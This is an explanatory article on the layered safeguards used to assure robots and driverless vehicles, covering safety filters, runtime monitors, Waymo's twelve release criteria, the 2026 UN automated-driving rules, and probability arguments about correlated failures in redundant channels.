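# Assurance stacks for AI that acts in the physical world: how the layers work and whether they reduce failures

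## What an assurance stack is and what each layer does

An assurance stack is the set of safeguards developers rely on to claim that an AI system that acts in the physical world, such as a driverless car, a warehouse robot or a drone, is safe enough to use. The safeguards, or layers, are predicting what will happen next, generating test scenarios, setting hard constraints on action, monitoring during operation, and deploying in stages. Some are used months before a machine reaches a customer, while others run many times a second as it moves.

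The central layer of the stack is a learned policy, a trained model that turns sensor data and a goal into proposed actions. In robots this is increasingly a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and a verbal instruction and outputs robot actions. The VLA OpenVLA has 7 billion parameters and learned from 970,000 robot demonstrations, according to *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a literature review by the founder of the firm STATE16. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) reports that VLAs already run in systems including autonomous vehicles, household assistants, industrial manipulators, surgical robots and field machinery.

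### Why an accurate model is not enough

A learned policy's mistakes become physical motion, which cannot be deleted like a chatbot's sentence or undone by a software patch. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, observe that physical dynamics can amplify a failure in perception, planning or control before anything corrects it. A gripper that closes a centimetre off may tip the cup over, and the policy then has to handle a scene created by its own error. A score on a fixed set of test images gives little information about how errors build up in this way.

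Accuracy also doesn't guarantee that the machine can carry out an action safely. A policy may pick the right pallet and the right aisle and still propose a speed too high for the brakes to stop the robot in time. Or's central claim is that a high probability under the policy does not certify an action as safe, because it reflects only the relative weight the model assigns to each action.

Refusing to act when in doubt can still leave people in danger. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and a robot arm that freezes while holding a pan of hot oil is still a hazard. Even a routine response can do harm in the wrong situation. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a driverless taxi dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street because the perception software misclassified the situation and the planner started to pull over when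 the car should have stayed where it was. Every refusal therefore needs a fallback, which is what the system does when it rejects an action or finds a fault. Fallbacks such as a controlled stop or a switch to a simpler controller each need their own testing.

### A robot in a warehouse aisle

Or works through an example that makes the problem concrete. The figures are illustrative and come from no particular machine. A robot with the instruction "move to the target pallet" travels down an aisle at 1.2 m/s. It takes 0.25 s to turn a sensor reading into a braking command, the brakes slow it at 1.6 m/s², and its engineers want 0.2 m to spare. The distance it needs is

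stopping distance = speed × latency + speed² ÷ (2 × braking) + margin

which comes to 0.30 m + 0.45 m + 0.20 m = 0.95 m. Now a stack of goods blocks part of the camera's view, and the robot can vouch for only 0.8 m of clear floor. It must not proceed. If it brakes at once it will roll 0.75 m and come to rest 5 cm short of the unseen area, with most of its margin gone.

### The five layers

All the layers refer to an operational design domain (ODD): the places, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a system is approved to operate. For the robot, this might be dry indoor aisles at up to 1.2 m/s. A narrow ODD makes every layer's task easier, but the system then needs a reliable way to detect that it has left the ODD (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*).

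| Layer | Takes in | Gives out | When it acts | Failure it targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Recent sensor data and a candidate action | A forecast of the scene | During operation, and in simulation before release | An action that looks fine now and turns dangerous a moment later |
| Scenario generation | The ODD, known hazards, operating logs | Test situations and a list of those the system fails | Before release and between releases | Rare situations that ordinary trials miss |
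| Constraints | A proposed action and the estimated state of the world | The same action, a changed one, or a refusal | During operation, before the action | An action that breaks a physical or operating limit |
| Monitoring | Sensor health, age of data, uncertainty, behaviour | A warning and a log | During operation | Inputs or estimates that no longer deserve trust |
| Staged deployment | Test results and the operating record | Permission to expand, or an order to pull back | Between releases | Faults that survived testing, while few people face the risk |

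Prediction often relies on a world model, a learned model that predicts how a scene will change, including in response to a proposed action. The system can then compare the likely results of several actions before choosing one. The forecast must cover at least the time the robot takes to stop. The warehouse robot needs 0.75 s to brake from 1.2 m/s, so with latency it stops a full second after an obstacle appears. A person walking at 1.4 m/s covers 1.4 m in that time. Or's formula omits this movement because it treats the obstacle as fixed, so 0.95 m is enough for a pallet but too little for someone walking towards the robot. Industrial practice is stricter. Under ISO/TS 15066, the specification for collaborative robots, the protective distance accounts for motion, intrusion and measurement uncertainty as well as reaction and stopping times, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) explain in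 *Physical AI*.

A scenario is a described or simulated situation in which engineers test the system's behaviour. Engineers can find useful scenarios with System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which examines each command for the ways it could cause harm: the controller may omit it, issue it when it is unsafe, issue it too early, too late or out of order, or hold it for the wrong length of time. Search algorithms can then find failures that would be expensive to find through ordinary trials. Gao and colleagues describe programs that vary the disturbances in a simulation until the system fails, or until they find the most likely way for it to fail. For the warehouse robot, such a search might vary floor grip. If a wet patch cuts braking to 1.2 m/s², the stopping distance rises to 1.10 m, and a check that still uses 0.95 m is wrong by 15 cm. The results depend on the simulator's physics and its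 list of disturbances, so a search that never varies floor grip will miss the wet patch.

The constraint layer checks actions in real time, usually with a safety filter, a component that changes or blocks any proposed action that would break a constraint. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the filter two aims. It must keep the system safe, which takes priority, and otherwise stay as close as possible to the action the main controller wanted. The paper also distinguishes the constraint set, which contains all states that satisfy the rules at this moment, from the safe set, which contains only those from which the controller can go on satisfying them. A car heading for a wall two feet away at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set because it has not hit the wall, but it is outside the safe set because braking can no longer prevent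 the crash.

A stopping-distance check is a simple way to keep a robot inside its safe set. Control barrier functions do a similar job for continuous motion, with more mathematics. In the blocked aisle, this layer catches the error. The available 0.8 m is less than the required 0.95 m, so the filter rejects the command however confident the policy is. At 1.0 m/s the required distance is only 0.76 m, so a robot that had already slowed to that speed before the blind spot could continue.

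The filter depends on a reliable estimate of clearance, which a runtime monitor helps provide. The monitor watches the system in operation and signals when its inputs, state or behaviour are no longer trustworthy. In Or's version of the check, the filter subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from the estimated clearance before comparing the result with the stopping distance. A monitor that detects a blocked camera should enlarge the allowance. A monitor cannot choose the response on its own. For example, a detector for unfamiliar inputs can flag that a scene differs from the training data, but Or notes that the flag does not determine whether a particular action is acceptable.

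Monitors also help identify underlying faults over time. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a car that should keep at least one metre from pedestrians. Repeated breaches by one car suggest a dirty or faulty sensor, while too many across a fleet suggest a problem with the design or its safety case (the structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use).

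Staged deployment limits how much harm an undiscovered fault can do. The operator might begin with two robots on the night shift, then add more robots, and later have them work among people during the day. A second survey called *Physical AI* (2026), subtitled *Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges*, holds that acceptance tests should cover the assigned task and also confirm that monitors, limits, fallback controllers and brakes work together when a fault occurs. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that a small first fleet needs evidence only for a small amount of operation, and that its operating record then provides evidence for the next, larger deployment. They concede to the safety engineer Philip Koopman that the early stages carry the greater estimated risk, and that the method is sound only if there was good reason for confidence before the first machine was deployed.

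### How a stale map defeats the check

If someone has put down a pallet in the aisle since the robot last updated its map, the map still shows, say, 3 m of open floor. The filter compares 3 m with 0.95 m and lets the command through. The instruction, "move to the target pallet", passes a wording check because its wording is harmless. The motor controller accepts the speed because it is within the controller's limits. The robot drives at the pallet, even though no component has crashed or raised an alarm.

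Or calls this a silent failure, meaning that the system accepts an invalid action while everything appears normal. Under his formal definition, a silent failure occurs when the system authorises an action that is invalid in the true state of the world, or one that the evidence available at the time was too weak to justify. Under the second condition, a robot that rushes through a blind spot has failed even if the floor happens to be empty and no accident is reported. This is the only condition a machine can test while it runs, because it has access only to its estimate of the world, not to the true state.

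Monitoring is the layer that could catch the stale map. A monitor can detect old data from timestamps and a wrong map from live range readings that contradict it. But if it compares the robot's position only with the same old map, it will detect no conflict. Gao and colleagues warn that a stale estimate can undermine both planning and filtering, which makes it a common-cause failure, a single fault that defeats several layers at once.

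A stack's exposure to failure depends on what its checks have to perceive. Bloomfield and Rushby contrast an unmanned aircraft that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace with a driverless car. A conventional navigation system can establish the aircraft's position, so its guard needs no machine learning. The car's guard has to detect pedestrians, and for that it usually depends on learned perception. If the guard and the policy share that perception, both will miss any pedestrian the software misses. Separate sensors for the guard, or a cruder program that treats every object as an obstacle to avoid, would help but would also cause false alarms. In one of their examples, a car's main system recognises a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, while the emergency backup detects an unidentified obstruction and brakes hard. Designers have to plan the layers together to keep them from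 interfering with each other.

### From logs to tests to the next release

The layers form a loop, which Or describes as generating scenarios, monitoring operation, discovering unusual cases and refining the safeguards. Suppose the warehouse robots log every mismatch between the map and live sensors, and most of the entries come from one loading bay. Engineers recreate those mismatches as scenarios, vary the position of the pallet and the age of the map, and find that the filter passes full-speed commands whenever the pallet arrived after the map was made. They change the rule so that the filter treats floor as clear only if live sensors confirm it. Then they rerun the older scenarios, since the stricter rule may halt robots for no reason. The results determine whether the fleet moves on to the day shift.

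Engineers who update the learned policy may not have to repeat all of this work. Hobbs and colleagues say one advantage of runtime assurance is that engineers can change the main controller without verifying the safety mechanism again. The mechanism's own guarantee still holds if its inputs are right and its model of the machine is good, but that guarantee does not cover the connections around it. Gao and colleagues want sensor interfaces, controller conventions, monitors and filters checked before any robot activates a new policy. They add that a rollback must restore a compatible configuration, not just the old model weights.

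The loop is weak at its first step because it improves the stack only where something recorded what went wrong. A silent failure that causes no collision leaves no record unless a monitor was comparing the two things whose mismatch would reveal it.

### Origins

Most of these ideas are older than learned policies. Nuclear engineers speak of defence in depth, and Bloomfield and Rushby describe the usual three layers in a power station. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes to keep it within safe bounds without stopping it, and a separate shutdown system, built and checked to the highest standard, stops it if the other two fail. Functional safety, the discipline behind the general standard IEC 61508 and the industrial robot standard ISO 10218, contributed systematic hazard analysis and Safety Integrity Levels, which grade how dependable each safety function has to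 be. Runtime assurance came from control engineering. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces it to the Simplex architecture, which pairs a high-performance controller with a verified baseline controller that takes over when safety conditions are under threat. The main controller can also be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016 in which an F-16 student pilot passed out in a turn over Arizona, and the aircraft's automatic ground-collision system rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

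### A safe system and a proven effect of its layers

Evidence about modern stacks comes from company and regulatory documents, mathematical arguments, simulation, experiments on robots, field studies of single safeguards, crash rates of driverless fleets, and investigations of failures. These sources support different conclusions. For example, a fleet's low crash rate is evidence that the whole system is safe in its ODD, but much weaker evidence that any one layer, or the layering itself, made it safe.

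Gao and colleagues distinguish comparisons of mechanisms, which hold everything else fixed, from comparisons of systems, which don't show which component caused the improvement. One of their cases illustrates this problem, although it measures task success rather than safety. A robot completed 116 of 120 trials when a small second model made quick corrections to its slow vision-language-action (VLA) model, compared with 50 of 120 after ordinary fine-tuning. The improvement can't be attributed to the corrections alone, because the new method also changed the training.

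Similarly, if the warehouse robot ran for a thousand hours without a collision, it would be unclear whether the filter had blocked dangerous commands, the policy had never proposed any, or the aisles had been empty. A direct test would run the same robots in the same aisles with and without the filter, but that is hard to justify once people work there. A safer substitute is to log every command the filter blocks and replay it in simulation to see which ones would have ended in a collision, though any errors in the simulator would affect the count.

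## What developers and rule-makers document about their stacks

Company papers and regulations are the most accessible evidence about assurance stacks, and they show which layers a developer claims to have. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has published the fullest account. It covers the AI in and around the car and how the company decides that a new software release is ready for the road.

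### Waymo's Driver, Simulator and Critic

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes three systems. The Driver is the learned policy that operates the car. The Simulator creates traffic scenes for training and testing the Driver, including collisions, bad weather and odd behaviour by other road users. The Critic grades driving in simulation and in logs from the road, and picks out the moments that went badly. Waymo adapts all three from one large world model, the Waymo Foundation Model. The adapted models are too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to imitate them.

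Waymo's foundation model processes sensor data through two components. One combines camera, lidar and radar readings for quick reactions, and the other, a vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini, interprets rare scenes from camera images. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is on fire ahead, and the vision-language model can prompt the car to turn round or take another route even if the lanes are physically clear. A decoder uses the outputs of both components to predict what other road users will do and to generate trajectories for the car.

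A separate onboard validation layer then verifies the Driver's trajectories, serving as the constraint layer of Waymo's stack. Waymo says this check is possible because the model outputs objects, their attributes and the layout of the road, as well as embeddings, the long lists of numbers that a neural network uses internally. A program can test a planned path against a list of objects with known positions, which would be much harder with embeddings alone.

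The validation layer may not be fully independent of the model it checks, because the decoder that generates the trajectories also generates signals for validating them. Waymo's post doesn't give the rules the layer applies, how often it rejects a trajectory, or what the car does after a rejection, so an outsider can't judge how good the safeguard is.

The three systems also form two learning loops. In the inner loop, the Driver practises in the Simulator, with the Critic's grades as rewards and penalties. In the outer loop, the Critic flags poor driving in the fleet's road logs. Waymo then generates better alternatives as training data, tests the result in the Simulator and uses the Critic to verify the fix. Waymo puts the new software into cars only after its own safety review. As with the warehouse robots' logs, the outer loop can correct only the poor driving that the Critic flags.

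### Twelve criteria for approving a release

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by Waymo employees, describes that safety review. The car industry and US vehicle law usually define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. This definition allows some residual risk but doesn't specify how much is reasonable.

Waymo sorts hazards into three classes, which it calls layers, although they are not safeguards. Architectural hazards come from the base vehicle, the sensors, the computers and the connections between them. Behavioural hazards come from the way the car drives. Operational hazards come from the service around the car, including its riders, remote assistance, roadside help and depot maintenance. Six of Waymo's twelve approval criteria deal with driving behaviour alone, and four cover all three classes.

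| What it tests | Criterion | What acceptance depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | System safety | Complete hazard analyses, with verified safety requirements |
| Engineering | Cybersecurity | Treatment of weaknesses according to ease of attack and possible harm |
| Engineering | Verification and validation | Explicit checks on every requirement, and an assessment of those that have not passed |
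| Crashes | Collision avoidance testing | Scores against a model of an attentive human driver |
| Crashes | Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles at each severity, against a human benchmark |
| Crashes | Vulnerable road users | Review of events near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| Crashes | High-severity assessment | Coverage of, and performance in, scenarios that could badly injure someone |
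| Everyday driving | Impeded progress | Rates of improper stops, strandings and slowing |
| Everyday driving | Rules of the road | Test scores and rates of rule-breaking |
| Known problems | Conservative severity estimates | A resolution for each bug, based on the worst plausible harm |
| Known problems | Risk management | Review and timely closure of any risk still above "very low" |
| Known problems | Field safety | Continuous monitoring of the fleet, with power to suspend the service |

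The crash criteria use two different human benchmarks. In collision avoidance testing, another road user starts a conflict, and Waymo compares the Driver with a model called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"). Waymo scores the Driver against the model in each scenario by whether it collides and how likely an injury would be. It grades scenarios in groups, so the Driver can do worse than the model in some of them and still pass. For predicted collision risk, Waymo estimates a rate for the whole fleet from collisions and near misses in testing and earlier operation, combined with simulations of how such events could have turned out. It then compares that rate with human drivers' rate. Real human crash rates include drunk and distracted drivers, so NIEON is the more demanding comparison in any one conflict.

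For the high-severity assessment, engineers check how many foreseeable dangerous scenarios they have covered and how quickly they are finding new ones. A falling discovery rate is encouraging, but it can also mean the search has become repetitive.

Waymo uses its criterion for impeded progress to guard against excessive caution. A safety filter that stopped the car whenever conditions were uncertain might avoid many collisions in tests but then leave cars stopped beside fast traffic. Waymo therefore counts improper stops, strandings (when someone has to retrieve the car) and slowing, especially near high-speed routes. It also estimates how much these events add to the collision rate.

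Several of the remaining criteria measure process. The system safety criterion, for example, depends partly on whether the team has finished its analyses and verified the resulting requirements. This helps show how carefully Waymo works, but a complete set of analyses can still miss a hazard.

### No total risk figure and no published thresholds

Waymo's reviewers consider all twelve results, numerical and otherwise, together to assess the residual risk, rather than adding them up. Favarò and colleagues call this "signal-based evaluation." They argue that no single method covers every hazard and that nobody can yet combine such varied sources of harm into one number.

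It is reasonable not to combine the criteria into a single score. Collisions per million miles, the percentage of analyses completed and the number of open issues have no common unit. A simple sum would also count some risks twice, because the review of vulnerable road users draws on events from all the other criteria, and impeded progress includes an estimate of added collisions. Good results on empty roads could also hide a serious weakness around cyclists in the total.

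The disadvantage is that no outsider can reproduce the decision, and Favarò and colleagues publish no pass thresholds. Waymo sets targets before each evaluation cycle, and Favarò and colleagues refer readers to other papers for how it sets some of them. They think industry and regulators should agree on minimum benchmarks, but only after discussing more precisely which measures to use. Readers can learn that Waymo compares its predicted collision rate with a human benchmark, but not how much better the Driver has to be or how confident the reviewers must be in the difference.

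The decision therefore depends on judgement. Each criterion has an owner who reports on the release, a committee of senior leaders drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the decision. The board also approves the targets. Setting them in advance makes it harder to relax them for a release that has missed them, though the public can't verify this. No criterion formally outranks the others, and newer ones are often used only for information at first. Favarò and colleagues say that one failing indicator rarely determines the decision, but they also report that single events have blocked entire deployments and restricted active ones.

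When the board approves a release, it also sets the terms of deployment. It can exclude dense fog from the operational design domain (ODD), introduce the release gradually, cap the fleet's mileage and divide that mileage among cities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Waymo predicts one serious crash per 10 million miles. Capping the fleet at 1 million miles lowers the expected number of serious crashes to 0.1, though the risk per mile stays the same. If the true rate is five times the prediction, the expected number is 0.5, and the company has a chance to notice the error before the fleet grows.

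### How Aurora organises its argument

Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, publishes its Safety Case Framework as a tree of claims with five main branches: the vehicle is proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving and resilient, and the company is trustworthy. "Proficient" covers driving when everything works, "fail-safe" covers faults, and "resilient" covers misuse and attack.

Waymo's twelve criteria are the branches of its safety case, so the case is organized by method of evaluation. A reader interested in fallbacks can go to Aurora's fail-safe branch, but in Waymo's scheme the relevant material is spread across system safety, impeded progress and field safety. Waymo's scheme gives a better idea of what the company measures. A reader can't use either scheme to rank the two developers, and Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to show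 that a vehicle is ready.

### What the standards and the UN rules require

Two standards shape much of this work. ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs even though nothing has broken. For example, a car may fail to recognise a person in an unusual costume even though its camera works and its software runs as written. Engineers who follow the standard classify scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or not, then try to shrink both hazardous groups. Many failures of learned policies are of this type, and Waymo's high-severity assessment addresses the same problem. UL 4600, now in its third edition, covers the evaluation of autonomous products. It requires a safety case and lists the topics the case should address, but it doesn't prescribe a design or a passing score for driving.

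The United Nations has taken a similar approach in the first global rules for automated driving, which its World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted in June 2026. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, describes several forms of evidence that manufacturers must combine:

- Audits examine the manufacturer's safety management system, which must cover the vehicle's whole life from development to use on the road.
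- Simulation, track tests and road tests provide evidence about driving. Manufacturers must show that their simulators are credible and explain their limits.
- In-service reporting requires manufacturers to monitor their vehicles, investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authorities and revise the list of hazards.

In the safety case, the developer uses this evidence to argue that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk. Authorities can demand demonstrations, audits or more tests if they doubt that argument. Combining the methods makes sense because each can expose errors in another. Simulation can cover thousands of rare situations, but a track test can show that the real brakes perform worse than the simulated ones, and road reports can reveal situations nobody simulated.

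An amendment proposed in June 2026 would have manufacturers describe how their automated driving systems respond to failures, such as through a fallback, redundancy, a diversity of systems or the removal of automated functions. The proposal appears in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), part of an index of vehicle-regulation documents.

Like Waymo's paper, the UN rules contain few numbers. The draft requires, for example, that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision", but Sidley notes that it sets no quantitative performance requirements. This was deliberate, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), in which the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

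The legal status of the global rules for self-driving cars in late 2026 depends on the country. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the forum adopted identical rules under two treaties. Countries in the 1958 Agreement recognise one another's approvals, so a manufacturer can sell a car approved in one of them in the others without further checks. For these countries, the text is UN Regulation No. 185, which is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified them of the draft on 30 July, and it takes effect six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of them object. UN News (2026) had suggested in June that it would take roughly a month. The European Union already has approval rules for fully automated vehicles under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

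The United States, Canada and China are outside the 1958 Agreement but voted for the same rules, as Global Technical Regulation No. 26, under a 1998 treaty. That treaty does not require countries to recognize each other's approvals. According to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road-safety agency NHTSA, each country starts its own process after the vote for adopting some or all of the text. Sidley expects that the United States will almost certainly not write it into law. NHTSA is instead working on voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases, and will take comments until July 2027.

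Regulators are still finding gaps. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists a British paper from September 2026 that identifies requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions that have no matching requirement. A Japanese paper discusses end-to-end systems, in which one AI model handles everything from perception to decisions. Japan is concerned that investigators may be unable to reproduce such a system's behaviour or find the cause of an accident. These systems could also be hard to check while they are driving, because they need not produce the list of objects and road features that Waymo says makes validation possible.

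### Safety cases and confirmation bias

A safety case can expose a weak assumption before it causes an accident. For the warehouse robot, the developer might claim that the robot always stops in time, argue that it compares its stopping distance with the clear floor ahead, and cite brake tests and the map's accuracy as evidence. A reviewer could then ask how old the map is allowed to be and discover the stale-map problem without a collision. A fixed braking test would probably miss that problem. Safety cases also suit systems that change often, because the developer has to show that the argument still holds after each update.

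The main objection to safety cases is that the developer starts with the conclusion that its robot is safe, and so tends to notice evidence that supports this and explain away evidence that doesn't. The US consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) supports safety cases in principle, but warns in its comments to NHTSA that they could become "unreviewed self-attestations" without independent evaluation. The risk is greatest in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA intervenes mainly after they are on the road.

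Defenders of safety cases reply that the developer can record evidence against its own argument and that someone independent can assess the result. Waymo does some of both. Favarò and colleagues explain that Waymo separates the people who write its safety case from those who run the tests, partly to reduce confirmation bias and partly to find "defeaters", or reasons the argument might fail. The test owners and other internal experts check the text for accuracy, and another internal reviewer looks for bias.

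These precautions should help with honest mistakes, but they protect less against commercial pressure because everyone involved works for the company that wants to launch the service. Consumer Reports proposes evaluation directed by NHTSA or verification by independent experts. The UN rules come closer to this, since authorities assess the evidence and can ask for more. An outside assessor still needs access to the underlying data and enough expertise to challenge it. Otherwise, the assessment will add another document without testing the evidence. Neither Waymo nor Consumer Reports offers data on whether independent review leads to fewer crashes.

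### Design intent and effect

These documents are good evidence of what Waymo intends its stack to do. They identify the safeguards, the people responsible for them and the grounds on which the company might hold back a release. An investigator who found that Waymo had skipped one of the twelve reviews could also cite the company's own paper against it. Favarò and colleagues caution that the criteria are not sufficient without supporting processes that they do not describe.

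Waymo's twelve criteria compare a release of the Driver with human drivers, earlier releases and internal targets. None compares the Driver with and without its onboard validation layer, so even if Waymo published every score and threshold, an outsider would not know how many collisions that layer prevents.

Consumer Reports wants crash reports to state whether the vehicle was outside its operational design domain (ODD), whether a relevant system failed, whether the car began a fallback to a safe stop and whether it had remote help. Investigators could then see which safeguards acted or failed to act in each crash. Consumer Reports also wants reports to include the miles driven with the system engaged, since a count of crashes means little without them.

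Such reports would still omit crashes that a safeguard prevented, but near misses could supply some of that information. GlobalAutoRegs lists a European Commission study of simple warning measures that used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large US study of human drivers. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the measures work as well for automated vehicles, a developer could compare how often its cars get into dangerous situations with how often a safeguard gets them out.

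## Probability arguments about combining safeguards

A developer can estimate how often unsafe actions get past a runtime monitor by multiplying the rate at which the learned policy proposes them by the fraction the monitor misses, provided the misses are independent of the causes of the policy's errors. For example, if the policy proposes one unsafe action every 10,000 hours and the monitor misses 1 in 100, one gets through every million hours on average.

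Now suppose that 5% of the policy's unsafe actions have a cause that also blinds the monitor every time, such as mud on a camera that both of them use. The monitor misses all of those and 1 in 100 of the rest:

share missed = 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.01) = 0.0595

Unsafe actions now get through 5.95 times per million hours, or about six times as often. A better monitor that missed only 1 in 1,000 of the other cases would lower the rate only to 5.1 per million hours. Halving the common causes to 2.5% would lower it to 3.5 with the original monitor, so adding a second camera may reduce failures more than improving the detector.

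Multiplication gives the right answer in both cases, provided the second number is the monitor's miss rate *on the occasions when the policy has already erred*. The mistake is to use a miss rate from somewhere else. A monitor may miss 1 in 100 of the test cases its engineers picked and 6 in 100 of the policy's real errors. (The sum also assumes that the fallback works whenever the monitor raises an alarm.)

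### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, separate people write versions of the same program, which run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. Software engineers once hoped that versions written separately would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

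Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to read simulated radar echoes, check 15 geometrical conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that testing wouldn't remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more random cases and compared their outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

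The programs were individually very reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, whereas the test statistic implies that independent failures would have produced only about 126 such cases. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases. Programs from different universities also shared faults, so one lecturer's teaching can't explain the overlap.

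Some of these mistakes were easy to make. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second possibility. This mistake caused one program to fail 37 times and another to fail 231 times, including all 37 cases in which the first failed.

The experiment covered one problem, and no program was longer than 1,004 lines. Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not carry over to other applications. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the work anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it.

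A recent repeat supports the original finding. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents and admitted 48 of the resulting programs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Voting still reduced the average number of failures usefully, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But this was far less than multiplying the failure rates would predict, since groups of independent programs with the same rates would have averaged less than one failure.

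Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, but Knight and Leveson thought that none of the common faults they found came from a flaw in it. On either account, a second programmer gives little protection against mistakes that the task makes likely.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain the mathematics behind this. They call each system that can respond to danger a channel, and each situation that needs a response a demand. For two complex channels A and B:

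chance both fail = (chance A fails × chance B fails) + covariance of difficulty

The covariance is positive when the demands that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. Suppose that 1 scene in 100 is hard because of low sun, and that two detectors each miss a pedestrian in 1 hard scene in 10 and never in an easy one. Each detector then fails in 1 scene in 1,000. Even if their misses within the hard scenes are independent, both fail in 1 scene in 10,000, which is 100 times the 1 in a million that multiplying their failure rates gives. The covariance can also be negative if scenes that are hard for one detector are easy for the other, which is what engineers hope for when they pair a camera with radar.

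### When one channel may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way round the covariance for one kind of design. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was free of faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and simple enough that an engineer might claim it has no design faults at all. They call such a channel "possibly perfect", where perfect means that it will never break the critical safety requirement however long it runs. The argument has four steps:

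1. Let pA be the chance that the complex channel A fails on a random demand. Let pB be the chance that the simple channel B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail.
2. A perfect B handles every demand, so the system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
3. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails every time A does. It no longer matters how their failures overlap.
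4. B's perfection is a fixed fact about its design and doesn't vary from one demand to the next. Learning that B is imperfect therefore says nothing about whether A will fail on this demand, and the chance of system failure is at most pA × pB.

The fourth step does not hold when the second channel is also complex, because a failure of A is evidence that the demand is hard, which makes B more likely to fail.

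In practice, assessors have to estimate pA and pB, and their doubts about the two may be linked. If A fails a test because the engineers misunderstood a requirement, B may rest on the same misunderstanding. Littlewood and Rushby collect all such doubts in a separate term, C, for common causes:

chance of system failure ≤ C + (1 − C) × pA × pB

They suggest 1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for pA and 1 in 100 for pB, which gives a total of about 2 in 100,000. Improving both pA and pB to 1 in 10,000 would reduce their product to 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be slightly above 1 in 100,000. As in the muddy camera example, the total cannot be lower than C, however much pA and pB improve.

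For a monitor watching a system that acts continuously, the formula uses rates, and a term M covers mechanisms that the two share, such as sensors:

rate of undetected failures ≤ M + (failure rate of the main system × chance the monitor is imperfect)

With one unsafe action per 10,000 hours and a 1 in 100 chance of an imperfect monitor, this gives one per million hours plus M. The 1 in 100 is now the chance that the monitor has any fault, rather than the share of unsafe actions it misses. A developer whose monitor has missed 1 unsafe action in 100 can't use this argument, because that monitor is certainly imperfect.

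The monitor also has to check the right thing. In 1997 a monitor on an American Airlines Airbus A300 treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data and triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays. The monitor worked as specified, but the aircraft was stalling and really was rolling that fast. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that the monitor's software can be perfect but the match between its rule and the danger cannot, because that match varies from one situation to the next. They also want much stronger evidence against false alarms when an alarm can itself cause harm.

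Proofs about newer designs often assume the conditions that are hardest to show in practice. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), for example, gives a safety guarantee for machine-learning systems that holds only if the safety layer never produces a fault within its verified domain and a stated independence condition is met. An engineer who uses the theorem still has to show that a real machine meets both assumptions.

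### Shared sensors and shared training data

A learned policy clearly fits channel A. A drone's airspace guard could qualify as channel B because it needs no machine learning. If a car's guard relies on learned perception, it is a second complex channel, and the covariance must be accounted for again.

Bloomfield and Rushby rank several designs on this basis. They regard a design whose guard has its own separately developed perception as still unassured unless something compares the two pictures of the world. Combining both sources into one picture provides weak assurance, and only a conventionally engineered backup provides strong assurance. In a car, such a backup may brake too often and too hard, so they value the learned safeguards mainly for reducing how often it has to step in.

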